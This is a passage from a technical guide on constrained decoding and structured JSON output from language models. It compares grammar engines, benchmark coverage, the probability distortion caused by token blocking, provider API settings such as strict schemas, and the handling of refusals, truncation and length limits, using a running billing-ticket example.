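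An engine can work out in advance how each token lines up with the units of the grammar, but this takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing methods needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars. Their method was 17.71 times faster, partly because it skips combinations of units that no token in the vocabulary can produce, but it is still far too slow for a schema that arrives with the request.

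### How engines keep the cost low

XGrammar recovers most of the benefit of an index by dividing the vocabulary into two groups. For most tokens, validity depends only on the position within the current rule, not on the rest of the stack, so the engine can compute it in advance. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of the current rule, because what may follow depends on which part of the grammar invoked that rule. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, there were only 1,134 of these. Dong and colleagues reduced the number to 120 by checking beforehand which characters can follow each rule.

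A plain pushdown automaton that checked every token took 65.8 milliseconds per step, about ten times as long as the model needs for a token on a fast server. The stored answers and a simpler grammar cut that to 0.018 milliseconds. The engine also works on the server's main processor while the graphics processor runs the model, so it adds almost no delay. For a JSON schema, one serving system took 6.3 milliseconds per token with XGrammar and 6.2 without it.

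These figures leave out preparation, which matters when schemas keep changing. An agent may have a hundred tools, each with its own schema, and the selection can change with each request. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools chosen at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but 79.9% of the parts had appeared in earlier requests. XGrammar-2 therefore stores the parts separately and prepares most of them only when the output reaches them. In tests with function calls, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. Total response time stayed within 6% of the time for unconstrained generation.

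XGrammar-2 also handles length limits more efficiently. Implemented directly, the ticket schema's `maxLength` of 160 requires a separate state for each number of characters already written, although these states hardly differ. XGrammar-2 replaces most of them with a counter, a change that alone reduced average preparation time on a large set of real schemas from 535 milliseconds to 5.4. Starting preparation later does slow the search for valid tokens, which took 126 microseconds (millionths of a second) per step in the finished system, compared with 45 in a basic version that prepared everything beforehand.

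The third major engine, llguidance, is the core of today's Guidance library. It prepares almost nothing in advance and computes the valid tokens during generation, using an Earley parser, which keeps track of every partly completed rule that could still apply. Li and colleagues measured version 1.2.0 at about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 in another. They also report that it produced empty outputs with one small model. However, they develop a competing engine, and the empty outputs could come from the serving software that connects llguidance to the model. If the model takes 6 milliseconds per token, an extra 1,000 microseconds is a noticeable delay unless the server can do this work while the model runs. XGrammar takes under 40 microseconds for JSON, which adds less than 1%.

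Commercial services face the same trade-off. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in 2024, a typical new schema took under 10 seconds to process and a complex one up to a minute. OpenAI then stored the result, so only the first request with each schema was delayed. The billing program uses one schema for every ticket, so even a slow compiler adds almost no delay overall.

### What engines support in practice

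A fast engine is of little use if it can't enforce the developer's schema. JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and some are hard to translate into a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as public code repositories, function-calling data and configuration files for server software, and used them to compare six systems: Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar, llama.cpp's engine, and the services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. Guidance performed best overall; the project that makes it also publishes the benchmark.

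The comparison distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A system has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error. It has empirical coverage if the output produced in the test also passes a validator. It has true coverage if it allows every output the schema allows and no others, but nobody can test that directly because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs. The compliance rate, which is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, estimates how far a developer can trust a system that has accepted a schema.

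The open-source engines all ran the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which produced one output per schema. An engine failed if compiling or generating took more than 40 seconds. The table covers 1,976 medium-sized schemas, with 30 to 100 fields each.

| System | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an engine | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
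| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

Gemini supported too few of these schemas to give a result. OpenAI's figures come from a different model, so its empirical coverage isn't directly comparable with the others. The time limit lowered Outlines' coverage considerably. On a simpler set of 1,707 function signatures, the four open-source engines achieved empirical coverage of 93% to 96%, and the model without an engine reached 90%. The ticket schema is much closer to those signatures than to the schemas in the table.

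Even so, a compliance rate of 66% is surprising for a method that is supposed to make invalid output impossible. The method guarantees that output follows the grammar the engine built, but that grammar may enforce less than the schema requires. To find out where this happens, the researchers used the official test suite for JSON Schema validators, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid data, and checked whether each engine would have allowed a model to write each example. The next table counts the test categories, out of 43, in which each fault occurred at least once.

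| Fault | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to compile the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Blocks valid data | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Allows invalid data | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but often enforced only part of it. Guidance rejected many schemas but nearly always fully enforced the ones it accepted. For the company, a rejection causes a visible error once, during development, when the developer can simplify the schema. Partial enforcement gives no such warning. For instance, the XGrammar version in this test did not support length limits on strings. An engine that accepts the ticket schema but ignores `maxLength` would let a 210-character summary through, and a developer who trusted the guarantee might have removed the check that would catch it.

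The low coverage of OpenAI and Gemini looks like a deliberate choice to reject schemas they couldn't enforce reliably. Developers who run their own engine should still validate its output. Validating a small object takes almost no time, and a failure would reveal a rule that the engine didn't enforce.

In the speed test, constraints made generation slower with some engines and faster with one. On the function signatures, the model alone took 15.4 milliseconds per token. llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30, and Outlines needed another 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Guidance took only 6.4 milliseconds, because it skips the model when the grammar allows only one continuation. For example, once an output has begun the field name `refund_amount`, the rest of the name is certain, so the engine can fill it in at once. Guidance filled in about 16 of the 42 tokens in a typical output this way.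 XGrammar required different serving software, on which it took 66.8 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 36.9.

With Guidance, the model scored about three points higher than it did unconstrained on each of three reasoning tasks, though other studies have found that required formats reduce quality.

These coverage figures describe versions from late 2024, and the order of the engines may well have changed. XGrammar has since added its compact handling of length limits. Li and colleagues ran the newer engine on the same schemas in 2026, but they measured its speed, not how many schemas it enforces correctly. The distinction between refusing a rule and ignoring it still applies to any engine.

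### Why blocking changes the odds among valid outputs

Blocking invalid tokens takes fewer calls than retrying until an output is valid, but the two methods can produce the same valid outputs in very different proportions.

Suppose the model is about to write the category for Dana's ticket about the double charge. Token A is `account`, with probability 0.9, and token B is `billing`, with probability 0.1. Both are among the company's five categories. After `billing`, the model always closes the string. After `account`, it closes the string only 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it continues to `accounting_error`, which is a sensible description of a double charge but isn't on the company's list.

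| Category | Model's own probability | With blocking | Retrying until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accounting_error` | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| `account` | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| `billing` | 10% | 10% | 53% |

With blocking, the first draw picks `account` 90% of the time because it is still valid at that point. The engine then blocks the invalid continuation, so the model has to close the string, and Dana's ticket goes to the people who handle passwords and logins. With retries, the program discards every `accounting_error` and starts over. The valid outcomes have a total probability of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, and `billing` accounts for 0.10 / 0.19 of that, or 53%. This takes an average of more than five calls per ticket.

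The cause is the rescaling in step 5. For any complete valid output z, Reddy and colleagues derive this relation between its probability under blocking, Q(z), and its original probability, P(z):

Q(z) = P(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The α values are the feasible masses at each step on the way to z. If their product were the same for every valid output, blocking would preserve the outputs' proportions. In the example, the feasible mass is 0.1 at the step that closes the string after `account`, so blocking raises the probability of that output tenfold, from 9% to 90%. The feasible mass is 1 at every step towards `billing`, so its probability stays at 10%. Blocking therefore favours outputs whose beginnings are probable under the model but whose endings are not.

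*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows `00000` and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings, all equally likely under the model. Sampling fairly among them would give `00000` a probability of 1/17. Blocking invalid tokens gives it 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then forces the other four to be 0.

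This distortion of the model's probabilities doesn't always do harm, and can even make the correct answer more likely. Suppose that for Sam's late deliveries, the model gives `ship` a probability of 0.9 but usually continues to `shipment_delay`, and gives `other` the remaining 0.1. With the same numbers, blocking puts the ticket in the correct category, `shipping`, 90% of the time, while retrying sends more than half of such tickets to `other`.

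### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, aimed to remove the distortion by sampling from the distribution that unlimited retries would produce, without running those retries. The ideal correction is to multiply each candidate token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to finish a valid output after that token. For Dana's ticket, that chance is 0.1 after `account` and 1 after `billing`. The products are 0.09 and 0.10, which rescale to the 47% and 53% in the table.

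That chance depends on every possible continuation, so computing it exactly is intractable in general. Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). It starts with ordinary blocking, which treats every valid token as if it leads to a valid output. Each time it generates an output, it records how much of the model's probability fell on blocked tokens and subtracts that amount from the beginnings that led to them. If its first output for Dana's ticket is `account`, it records that 0.81 of the 0.9 leads to something invalid, and the proportions are correct from the second output onwards. In tests on code generation and language tasks, its outputs often had a higher probability under the model than those from ordinary blocking.

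*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that real grammars offer far more ways to go wrong, and that the algorithm must encounter each one before it can correct for it. ASAp can take thousands of samples to begin converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). The billing program needs one output per ticket, and ASAp's first output for a new prompt is the same as ordinary blocking would produce.

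Özgü and colleagues do the learning before generation. Their system, SHIM, draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, checks which are valid, and trains a small model to predict validity from the engine's current position in the grammar and the candidate token. SHIM then uses this prediction as the correction during generation. On average, it came four to five times closer to the target than plain blocking, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The tests used database queries and a small logical language, so the gain for typical JSON schemas is unknown. The correction reflects the average training sample and doesn't account for the text of Dana's ticket, which might be much more or less likely than average to lead to `accounting_error`.

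A third approach trains the language model to work under the grammar. In *GrammarRL* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed only a single pass to do best on two tasks, ahead of methods that generate ten candidates and select or reweight them. On one of the tasks, none of those sampling methods did meaningfully better than blocking invalid tokens and choosing the most likely valid one at each step, and the most elaborate did clearly worse. This suggests that correcting the probabilities doesn't guarantee better answers.

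For most companies, the correction may not be worthwhile yet. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the accuracy that open models lose in structured formats to the request for the format in the prompt, and only a small part to blocking. A simpler way to reduce the distortion is to use the prompt to make valid tokens more likely. If the prompt lists the five categories, the model is much less likely to begin writing `accounting_error`, so the engine has less to block. Using a grammar without describing the format in the prompt can fail badly. Lee and colleagues dropped that set-up from their experiments because it produced incoherent output.

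## What JSON mode, function calling and strict schemas guarantee

A company that uses a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's API can't install its own grammar engine on the provider's servers, so it has to choose among the settings the API offers. Their guarantees differ a good deal, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Setting | What the provider promises | What it leaves to the model |
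|---|---|---|
| JSON mode | The reply parses as JSON | Field names, types and values |
| Function calling | Best effort at fitting the schema | Whether to call a function, which one, and all the arguments |
| Forced tool choice | The model calls a function | The arguments, and the choice of function if there are several |
| Strict tools | Any call has a valid name and arguments that fit the schema | Whether to call a function, and the values |
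| Strict answers | The reply fits the schema | The values |

### JSON mode

OpenAI announced JSON mode at its developer conference on 6 November 2023 (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). When a developer sets `response_format` to `{"type": "json_object"}`, the API constrains the model to produce what OpenAI called a syntactically correct JSON object. OpenAI introduced the setting because asking for JSON in the prompt worked well but the models occasionally wrote something that didn't parse, according to the documentation at the time, which Mazur quotes in *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo’s JSON mode* (2023).

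For Dana's ticket, JSON mode rules out the greeting and the code fence, but it has no schema, so wrong field names and types still get through. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about a later launch, Willison writes that in his experience the output was usually valid JSON, but there was always a chance of something going wrong. According to his notes from OpenAI's 2024 conference, the company said that output in JSON mode could still contain invented parameters or wrong types.

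The developer also has to ask for JSON in the prompt. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, the model may otherwise write blank space until it reaches the token limit. Token blocking probably explains this. JSON allows spaces and line breaks between its parts, so if the model was about to write prose, the engine blocks the most likely words, and a space may be the most likely token left. The API therefore rejects any request that doesn't contain the string "JSON". This usually catches a missing instruction, but the request would still pass if a customer's ticket happened to mention JSON.

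OpenAI now recommends strict schemas wherever the model supports them and leaves JSON mode to older models such as gpt-4-turbo. Other companies that host models handle JSON mode differently. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, Databricks doesn't support it for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and accepts only requests with a schema. Baseten's *JSON mode* warns that one model it hosts, Muse Spark Open, accepts the setting without constraining the output. Accepting the setting but ignoring it is riskier for the billing program, because the request succeeds and the developer has no reason to suspect a problem.

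### Function calling without enforcement

Function calling is slightly older than JSON mode. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) introduced it for gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The developer describes one or more functions, each with a name and a JSON Schema for its arguments. For the support desk, one function could be `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount.

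1. The company's software sends the ticket and the list of functions to the model.
2. The model replies with the name of a function and the arguments for it.
3. The company's software runs the function.
4. The software sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a final reply or calls another function.

The model never runs functions. OpenAI had fine-tuned the two models (trained them further on examples of the task) to recognise when a ticket or question needed a function and to write JSON that matched the function's description. The format depended mainly on this training, since the announcement mentions no blocking of tokens. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that the API puts the function descriptions in the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), using a notation the model was trained on. The schema is therefore part of the prompt, and the developer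 pays for it as input.

OpenAI still describes function calls without strict mode as best effort, but it keeps JSON mode on for them, so the arguments should at least parse. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without enforcement, Claude might supply `"2"` or `"two"`. It might also omit a required field.

Some developers used function calling only to get formatted data. Willison, for example, wrote a data-extraction plug-in that defined a function he never intended to run, and read the arguments. The ticket classifier could use a function called `record_ticket` in the same way. The program would then have to handle replies that contain no call, or that contain text alongside the call.

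OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the code already knows, which leaves fewer values that need a guarantee. If a customer has already selected an order on the website, the code can attach the order number itself, and the model only has to call `submit_refund()` with no arguments. A schema can require an order number to be a string of eight digits, but it can't ensure that the number matches the customer's order.

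### Forced tool choice

By default, the model may call no function, one, or several. The `tool_choice` parameter limits these options. In OpenAI's API, `required` makes the model call at least one function, and naming a function makes it call exactly that one. Anthropic's equivalents are `any` and `tool`.

Forcing the model to call a function does not make the arguments any more reliable. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Define tools* therefore recommended combining `any`, which forces a call, with strict mode, to guarantee both the call and the format of its arguments.

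Forcing a function call can also make the model call a function that doesn't fit the request. If `issue_refund` is the only function and a customer asks how to change a password, the model still has to call `issue_refund` with some order number and amount. A second function for such tickets would give it an alternative.

Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, from its 2025 documentation, states that a model under forced choice writes no reasoning before the call, even if the prompt asks for some. Forced choice also didn't work with extended thinking, a setting that has the model reason at length before it answers. Anthropic wrote that, based on its testing, it expected no loss of performance, but it gave no figures there.

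Anthropic's newest models no longer accept forced choice. The current edition of Anthropic's *Define tools* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as models that return a 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request, when a developer uses it. The *Claude Platform release notes* date the last two models to 9 November 2026. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept forced choice but skip thinking when it is used.

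For models that don't support forced tool calls, Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* suggests keeping the default setting, naming the tool in an instruction, and using strict mode for the arguments. This guarantees the format of any call, but the model may still not make one. For a classifier that must return an object for every ticket, the alternative on the same page is a better fit, which is to apply a strict schema to the model's answer.

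### Strict schema mode

OpenAI launched strict schema mode on 6 August 2024 under the name Structured Outputs, and justified it with results from its own schema test. The older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%, while the new gpt-4o-2024-08-06, trained on complicated schemas, scored 93%. Adding constrained decoding raised the new model's score to 100%.

OpenAI considered 93% too low because a model's behaviour is inherently non-deterministic. Further training can make errors rarer but can't eliminate them, and developers would still have had to write code to handle the one reply in 14 that failed.

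The three figures are now old, and a vendor reported them about its own product. The first two are for models released 14 months apart, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to schema training. The 100% figure is the least informative, because a correctly built engine will score 100% on any number of schemas it fully supports, as long as the model finishes its reply.

Strict mode can apply to tool calls or to answers. For tool calls, the developer adds `strict: true` to the function's definition, and OpenAI promises that if the model calls the function, the arguments will follow the schema. For answers, the developer puts a schema in `response_format`, and the whole reply must fit it. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, explained that a function call could come with text such as "Let me look up that flight for you", whereas a strict answer contains only the JSON.

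Sanders also explained why OpenAI hadn't made strict mode the default. The first request with a new schema is slow, some schemas use rules that the API doesn't support, and failures under constraints are "rarer but more catastrophic". The model can get stuck in a loop and print technically valid output without ever closing the object. The developer then waits for the request to reach the token limit and pays for all the output.

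At launch, the new model could write up to 16,384 tokens at $10 per million, so a runaway reply could cost about 16 cents, compared with 0.06 cents for an ordinary ticket object of around 60 tokens. Developers can reduce the loss by setting a lower maximum for output tokens, provided it leaves room for the longest legitimate reply. Sanders still thought developers would want strict mode in 99% of cases.

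Anthropic followed 15 months later, opening a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on 14 November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). The feature became generally available for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 4 February 2026. That same month, AWS added it to Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, for Claude and some open models (*Structured outputs now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Google's Gemini API already accepted schemas by late 2024, when tests for JSONSchemaBench found that it supported few of the harder ones.

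As of late 2026, strict mode is the normal choice at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic offers it on all its current models, and OpenAI recommends always enabling it for functions. If a developer omits `strict`, the older of OpenAI's two main APIs, Chat Completions, stays non-strict. The newer one, Responses, tries to convert the schema into a form that strict mode accepts. If that fails, it falls back to best effort, as OpenAI documents, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. This fallback matters more than it used to because GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, requires the Responses API for tool calls. Setting `strict: true` avoids the problem, because the API then rejects an unsuitable schema with an error that the developer sees on the first test.

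Strict mode doesn't cover every function call. If a fine-tuned OpenAI model calls several functions in one turn, strict mode is off for those calls. Anthropic rejects the setting for its ready-made tools that operate a computer or browser.

OpenAI also lets developers restrict a tool's input to formats other than JSON by supplying a grammar, written either as a regular expression or in Lark notation. The llguidance engine enforces the grammar. A company could use a grammar to make the model write a date or product code in one exact layout. OpenAI advises keeping these grammars simple. A badly fitting one can make the model produce long, repetitive text that obeys the grammar but makes no sense.

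Both companies supplement blocking with other measures. OpenAI trained its models on schemas, and Anthropic's API adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, which customers pay for as input tokens. This is a sensible precaution because output can deteriorate badly when a grammar forces a format that the prompt doesn't describe.

### Replies that break the schema anyway

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes several cases in which the reply may not fit the schema, although the company promised in its launch post that developers' code would not need failover logic or complex error handling.

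Refusals take precedence over the schema. If a customer pastes a threat against a courier into a ticket, for example, the model might decline to process it on safety grounds. Claude's response then has the stop reason `refusal`, and its text may be an ordinary sentence. The response still has status code 200, which means success, and Anthropic charges for the tokens. Code that checks only for network errors would pass that sentence to the parser.

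OpenAI puts a refusal in a separate field, `refusal`, next to the one that would hold the object. In the sample response that OpenAI published in 2024, this field contains the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The sample's `finish_reason` is `stop`, which also marks a normal, complete reply, so a program that checks only `finish_reason` will miss OpenAI's refusals.

Anthropic warns that Claude might refuse a request if the schema includes a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI recommended such a reasoning field to improve answers, so a schema that follows OpenAI's advice may cause Claude to refuse.

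Truncation is the other main exception. Constrained decoding ensures that each token could lead to a valid object, but it can't ensure that the model gets to the end before the token limit. A reply to Dana's ticket might stop here:

```json
{"category": "billing", "refund_amount": 24.99, "summary": "Customer paid twice for
```

A strict parser rejects this text. A program that repairs malformed JSON could add the missing quotation mark and brace, and the result would pass the schema even though its summary is only half a sentence. If `refund_amount` were the last field and the limit fell after the first digit of 24.99, the repair would produce a valid object with a refund of $2.

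Both providers clearly report truncation. OpenAI's Chat Completions API sets `finish_reason` to `length`, its Responses API sets the status to `incomplete` with the reason `max_output_tokens`, and Anthropic's API sets the stop reason to `max_tokens`. OpenAI also reports `content_filter` when its filter interrupts a reply because of restricted content, and that reply may also contain only part of an object.

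Developers can also cause output to end early by using stop sequences, which are strings that end generation as soon as the model writes them. OpenAI's API reports these endings as `stop`, the same value it uses when the model finishes on its own, so developers who use stop sequences can't tell from that value alone whether the object is complete.

### The schemas an API will accept

Neither provider supports the whole of JSON Schema, and their subsets differ in ways that matter to a company that wants to use both.

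| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, but a required field may allow `null` | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields that the schema doesn't name | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| Number of items in a list | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
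| Fields with more than one possible type | Supported, with no separate limit stated | Up to 16 per request |
| Overall size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, plus internal limits on the grammar |

Suppose the company scans warranty forms with 20 fields, any of which a customer may leave blank. For OpenAI, the schema must list all 20 as required and give each one two types, such as string and null. Anthropic would reject that schema, because it allows at most 16 fields with two types. It would accept a version with 20 optional fields, but OpenAI would reject that one. The company needs two schemas, and the program that reads the forms must treat a null field and a missing field the same way.

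Anthropic limits schema complexity because it has to compile every schema into a grammar. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, since the field may be present or absent. In the worst case, 24 optional fields would allow 2²⁴ combinations, or nearly 17 million. Fields with several types also increase the compilation work exponentially. These features interact, so a request can stay below every published limit and still fail with the message that the schema is too complex to compile. The API also stops any compilation that takes more than 180 seconds.

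When a request hits these limits, Anthropic advises making more fields required, flattening nested objects, or splitting the tools across several requests. It also suggests using strict mode only for tools where a violation would cause serious problems. A support agent with 30 tools could enforce the schema for `issue_refund` but not for the search tools, since a malformed search can be retried with little harm.

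Most of these restrictions produce an error as soon as the developer tries the schema, but Anthropic documents one that doesn't always. A developer might want an object whose field names aren't known in advance, such as an order that maps each product code to a quantity. The API accepts a schema for an object with no named fields, but it forbids any field the schema doesn't name, so Claude can only return an empty object. The official Python and TypeScript libraries send such a schema without raising an error, whereas the Java and Ruby libraries raise one. A developer using Python would therefore get a valid but empty object for every order. The schema can avoid this by using a list in which each item has one field for the product code and another for the quantity.

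What a schema guarantees depends on the hosting service as well as the model. Databricks allows at most 64 field names in a schema and doesn't enforce `maxLength` or limits on the size of objects. A company that moves its ticket classifier to another host should test the schema again, even if the model stays the same.

### Field order and capital letters

The remaining exceptions affect replies that finish normally and look right.

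OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, while Anthropic's write all the required fields before the optional ones. The JSON standard treats an object's fields as unordered, so the difference doesn't affect parsing. It can still affect the content, because a model can draw only on what it has already written. If a developer puts an optional `calculation` field before a required `refund_amount` field so that the model works out the sum first, Claude will still write the refund amount before the calculation. Marking every field as required restores the intended order.

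Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list. In its example, the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", but the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3". The change typically affects the first letter of a word after a space. The response still completes normally, with no error or special stop reason.

The company's five categories are single words in lower case, so they are probably safe. A category named "Late delivery" would be riskier. If the model returned "Late Delivery", a program that compares the strings exactly would find no match and might file the ticket under "other". Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values, and avoiding lists where two values differ only in capitalization.

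This exception also limits what "guarantee" means. A validator that applies the schema literally would reject "Late Delivery", even though OpenAI advertises that developers needn't worry about an invalid value where the schema gives a fixed list, and Anthropic promises "always valid" output earlier on its page.

### How software libraries rewrite the schema

Most developers make these requests through the provider's SDK (software development kit), a code library that builds the request and reads the response. Anthropic's SDKs also rewrite schemas that contain rules the API doesn't support.

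The ticket schema contains one such rule, the `maxLength` of 160 on the summary. When the developer uses an SDK helper such as `parse()` in Python, the SDK removes the rule from the schema and adds it to the field's description, a piece of text meant for the model to read. The summary field then looks like this:

```json
"summary": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "{maxLength: 160}"
}
```

The grammar now allows a summary of any length. The model will probably try to follow the 160-character limit in the description, but the limit is no longer enforced. The developer may not know this, because the code still includes `maxLength`.

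Whether the reply is checked against the original schema depends on how the developer calls the API. `parse()` does check it, so it catches a 210-character summary after the model has written it. This is ordinary validation, and the company needs a retry loop to go with it. `transform_schema()` only returns the rewritten schema for the developer to send separately, and nothing checks the reply against the original unless the developer adds that check. A developer who bypasses the SDK and sends the original schema directly gets a 400 error.

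The same thing happens to limits on numbers. Suppose the company adds a `maximum` of 500 to `refund_amount` as a safeguard. Anthropic's SDK moves the limit into the description and checks the value afterwards. OpenAI enforces the limit during generation, which may not be safer. If a customer asks for $1,200 and the model has written `120`, the engine has to block a final zero because it would take the amount over 500. The model could then end the number there and refund $120. With Anthropic's method, the model can write `1200`, and the validator stops the payment. A spending limit belongs in the company's own code, which can send any ticket over the limit to a person.

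### Checks before the program acts

Baseten tells its customers to handle refusals, output limits and network errors before they accept a parsed result, and OpenAI's sample code makes similar checks. The order matters, because each check relies on the one before it. For the billing program and OpenAI's Chat Completions, the code could look like this:

```python
choice = response.choices[0]

if choice.finish_reason != "stop":      # truncated or filtered
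    send_to_person(ticket)
elif choice.message.refusal:            # refused on safety grounds
    send_to_person(ticket)
else:
    data = json.loads(choice.message.content)   # parse
    validate(data, full_schema)                 # check every rule
    pay_refund(data)
```

The program should check the stop reason first because a truncated reply can look valid once a lenient parser has repaired it. Refusals need a separate check with OpenAI's API, which can report `stop` for a refusal. Anthropic's API reports both truncation and refusal in the stop reason, so the program should check it for `max_tokens` and `refusal` before reading any text.

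Parsing should rarely fail after those two checks. When it does, the likely causes are a host that ignores the setting or a stop sequence that ended the reply early. The code shouldn't try to repair the text, because a complete reply from a provider that enforces the schema would not ordinarily be missing a brace. `json.loads` raises an error, so the program never reaches the payment.

The last check uses the developer's original schema, including `maxLength` and any other rule that the provider's API or SDK left out. With Claude, the program should first match the category to the company's list, ignoring case, so that it doesn't reject a category over capitalization alone.

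Failures at different steps need different handling. A truncated reply needs a higher token limit, because a retry at the old limit will probably stop in the same place. But if the model was producing endless blank space or repetition, a higher limit only raises the bill, so the company should log the text and correct the prompt or the schema. A summary that is too long may well be shorter on a retry, especially if the retry includes the validator's message. A refusal should go to a person, who can read the threat against the courier and decide what to do.

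## How to hold output to an exact length

Of all the rules in the ticket schema, the 160-character limit on the summary is probably the easiest to lose on the way to the model. For Sam's ticket about the late deliveries, a model might write:

> Customer reports that both deliveries arrived late, asks for the two delivery fees of $18 each to be refunded, and gives the total as $40, although the two fees add up to only $36.

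The sentence is accurate, but it has 180 characters. The limit falls right after "although the two fees".

When a text exceeds a 160-character limit, the result depends on where the program sends it. A PostgreSQL column declared as `varchar(160)` rejects the text with an error, and the program fails to save the record. MySQL does the same by default, but with strict mode off it stores the first 160 characters and issues only a warning. A text-message gateway typically accepts a 180-character text, splits it into two messages and charges for both. A single message holds 160 characters, but each part of a split message holds only 153, because the phone needs the remaining space for instructions on joining the parts.

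### Characters, bytes, words and tokens

JSON Schema's `maxLength` counts characters, but the receiving system may count something else. Oracle's `VARCHAR2(160)` column counts bytes by default. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, "é" takes two bytes and most emoji take at least four, so a 158-character summary containing one of each won't fit. In a text message, a single emoji, curly apostrophe or long dash usually reduces the limit from 160 characters to 70, because the gateway switches the whole message to another encoding. The calling program should replace curly apostrophes and long dashes with plain characters, then count the length in the receiving system's unit.

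The model generates tokens, which match none of these units. To stay within 160 characters, it has to track how many characters its tokens contain and end the sentence in time. Small models are bad at this kind of counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families counted letters about as accurately as random guessing, at 33%. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer every time, typically 1.

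Models also misjudge the length of text they have just written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three small open models write 1,000 summaries and then estimate their length. The errors were larger for longer summaries. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of length instructions, asked models to add a word count to their answers. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the word count requested in the prompt even when its text had a different length.

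The requested length affects when a model stops. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B for longer texts, up to 2,048 words, both models assigned a lower probability to the token that ends a reply. This makes a longer reply more likely but doesn't give the model an exact count.

### Seven methods compared

| Method | Does it guarantee the limit? | What it does to the text |
|---|---|---|
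| Instruction in the prompt | No | The model writes whole sentences, sometimes too many |
| Token cap | Only in tokens | Cuts the reply off, usually leaving broken JSON |
| `maxLength` in an enforced schema | Yes | Closes the string at the limit, possibly mid-sentence |
| Pattern or grammar that counts | Yes, if the provider accepts it | The same, but it can also dictate the last character |
| Several candidates | Only if one of them fits | Leaves the chosen text intact, but favours brief versions |
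| Retry with the measured length | No | The model rewrites the text and may drop a detail |
| Training on length instructions | No | The model writes closer to the target from the start |

### How well models follow a length instruction

LIFEBench is the broadest test of plain instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese, with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). Each task asked for exactly, at most or at least the target length. The table shows five models' average error on exact targets, as a share of the target length.

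| Model | 32 words | 128 words | 1,024 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2% | 5% | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 20% | 12% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 12% | 57% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 18% | 15% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 39% | 48% | 108% |

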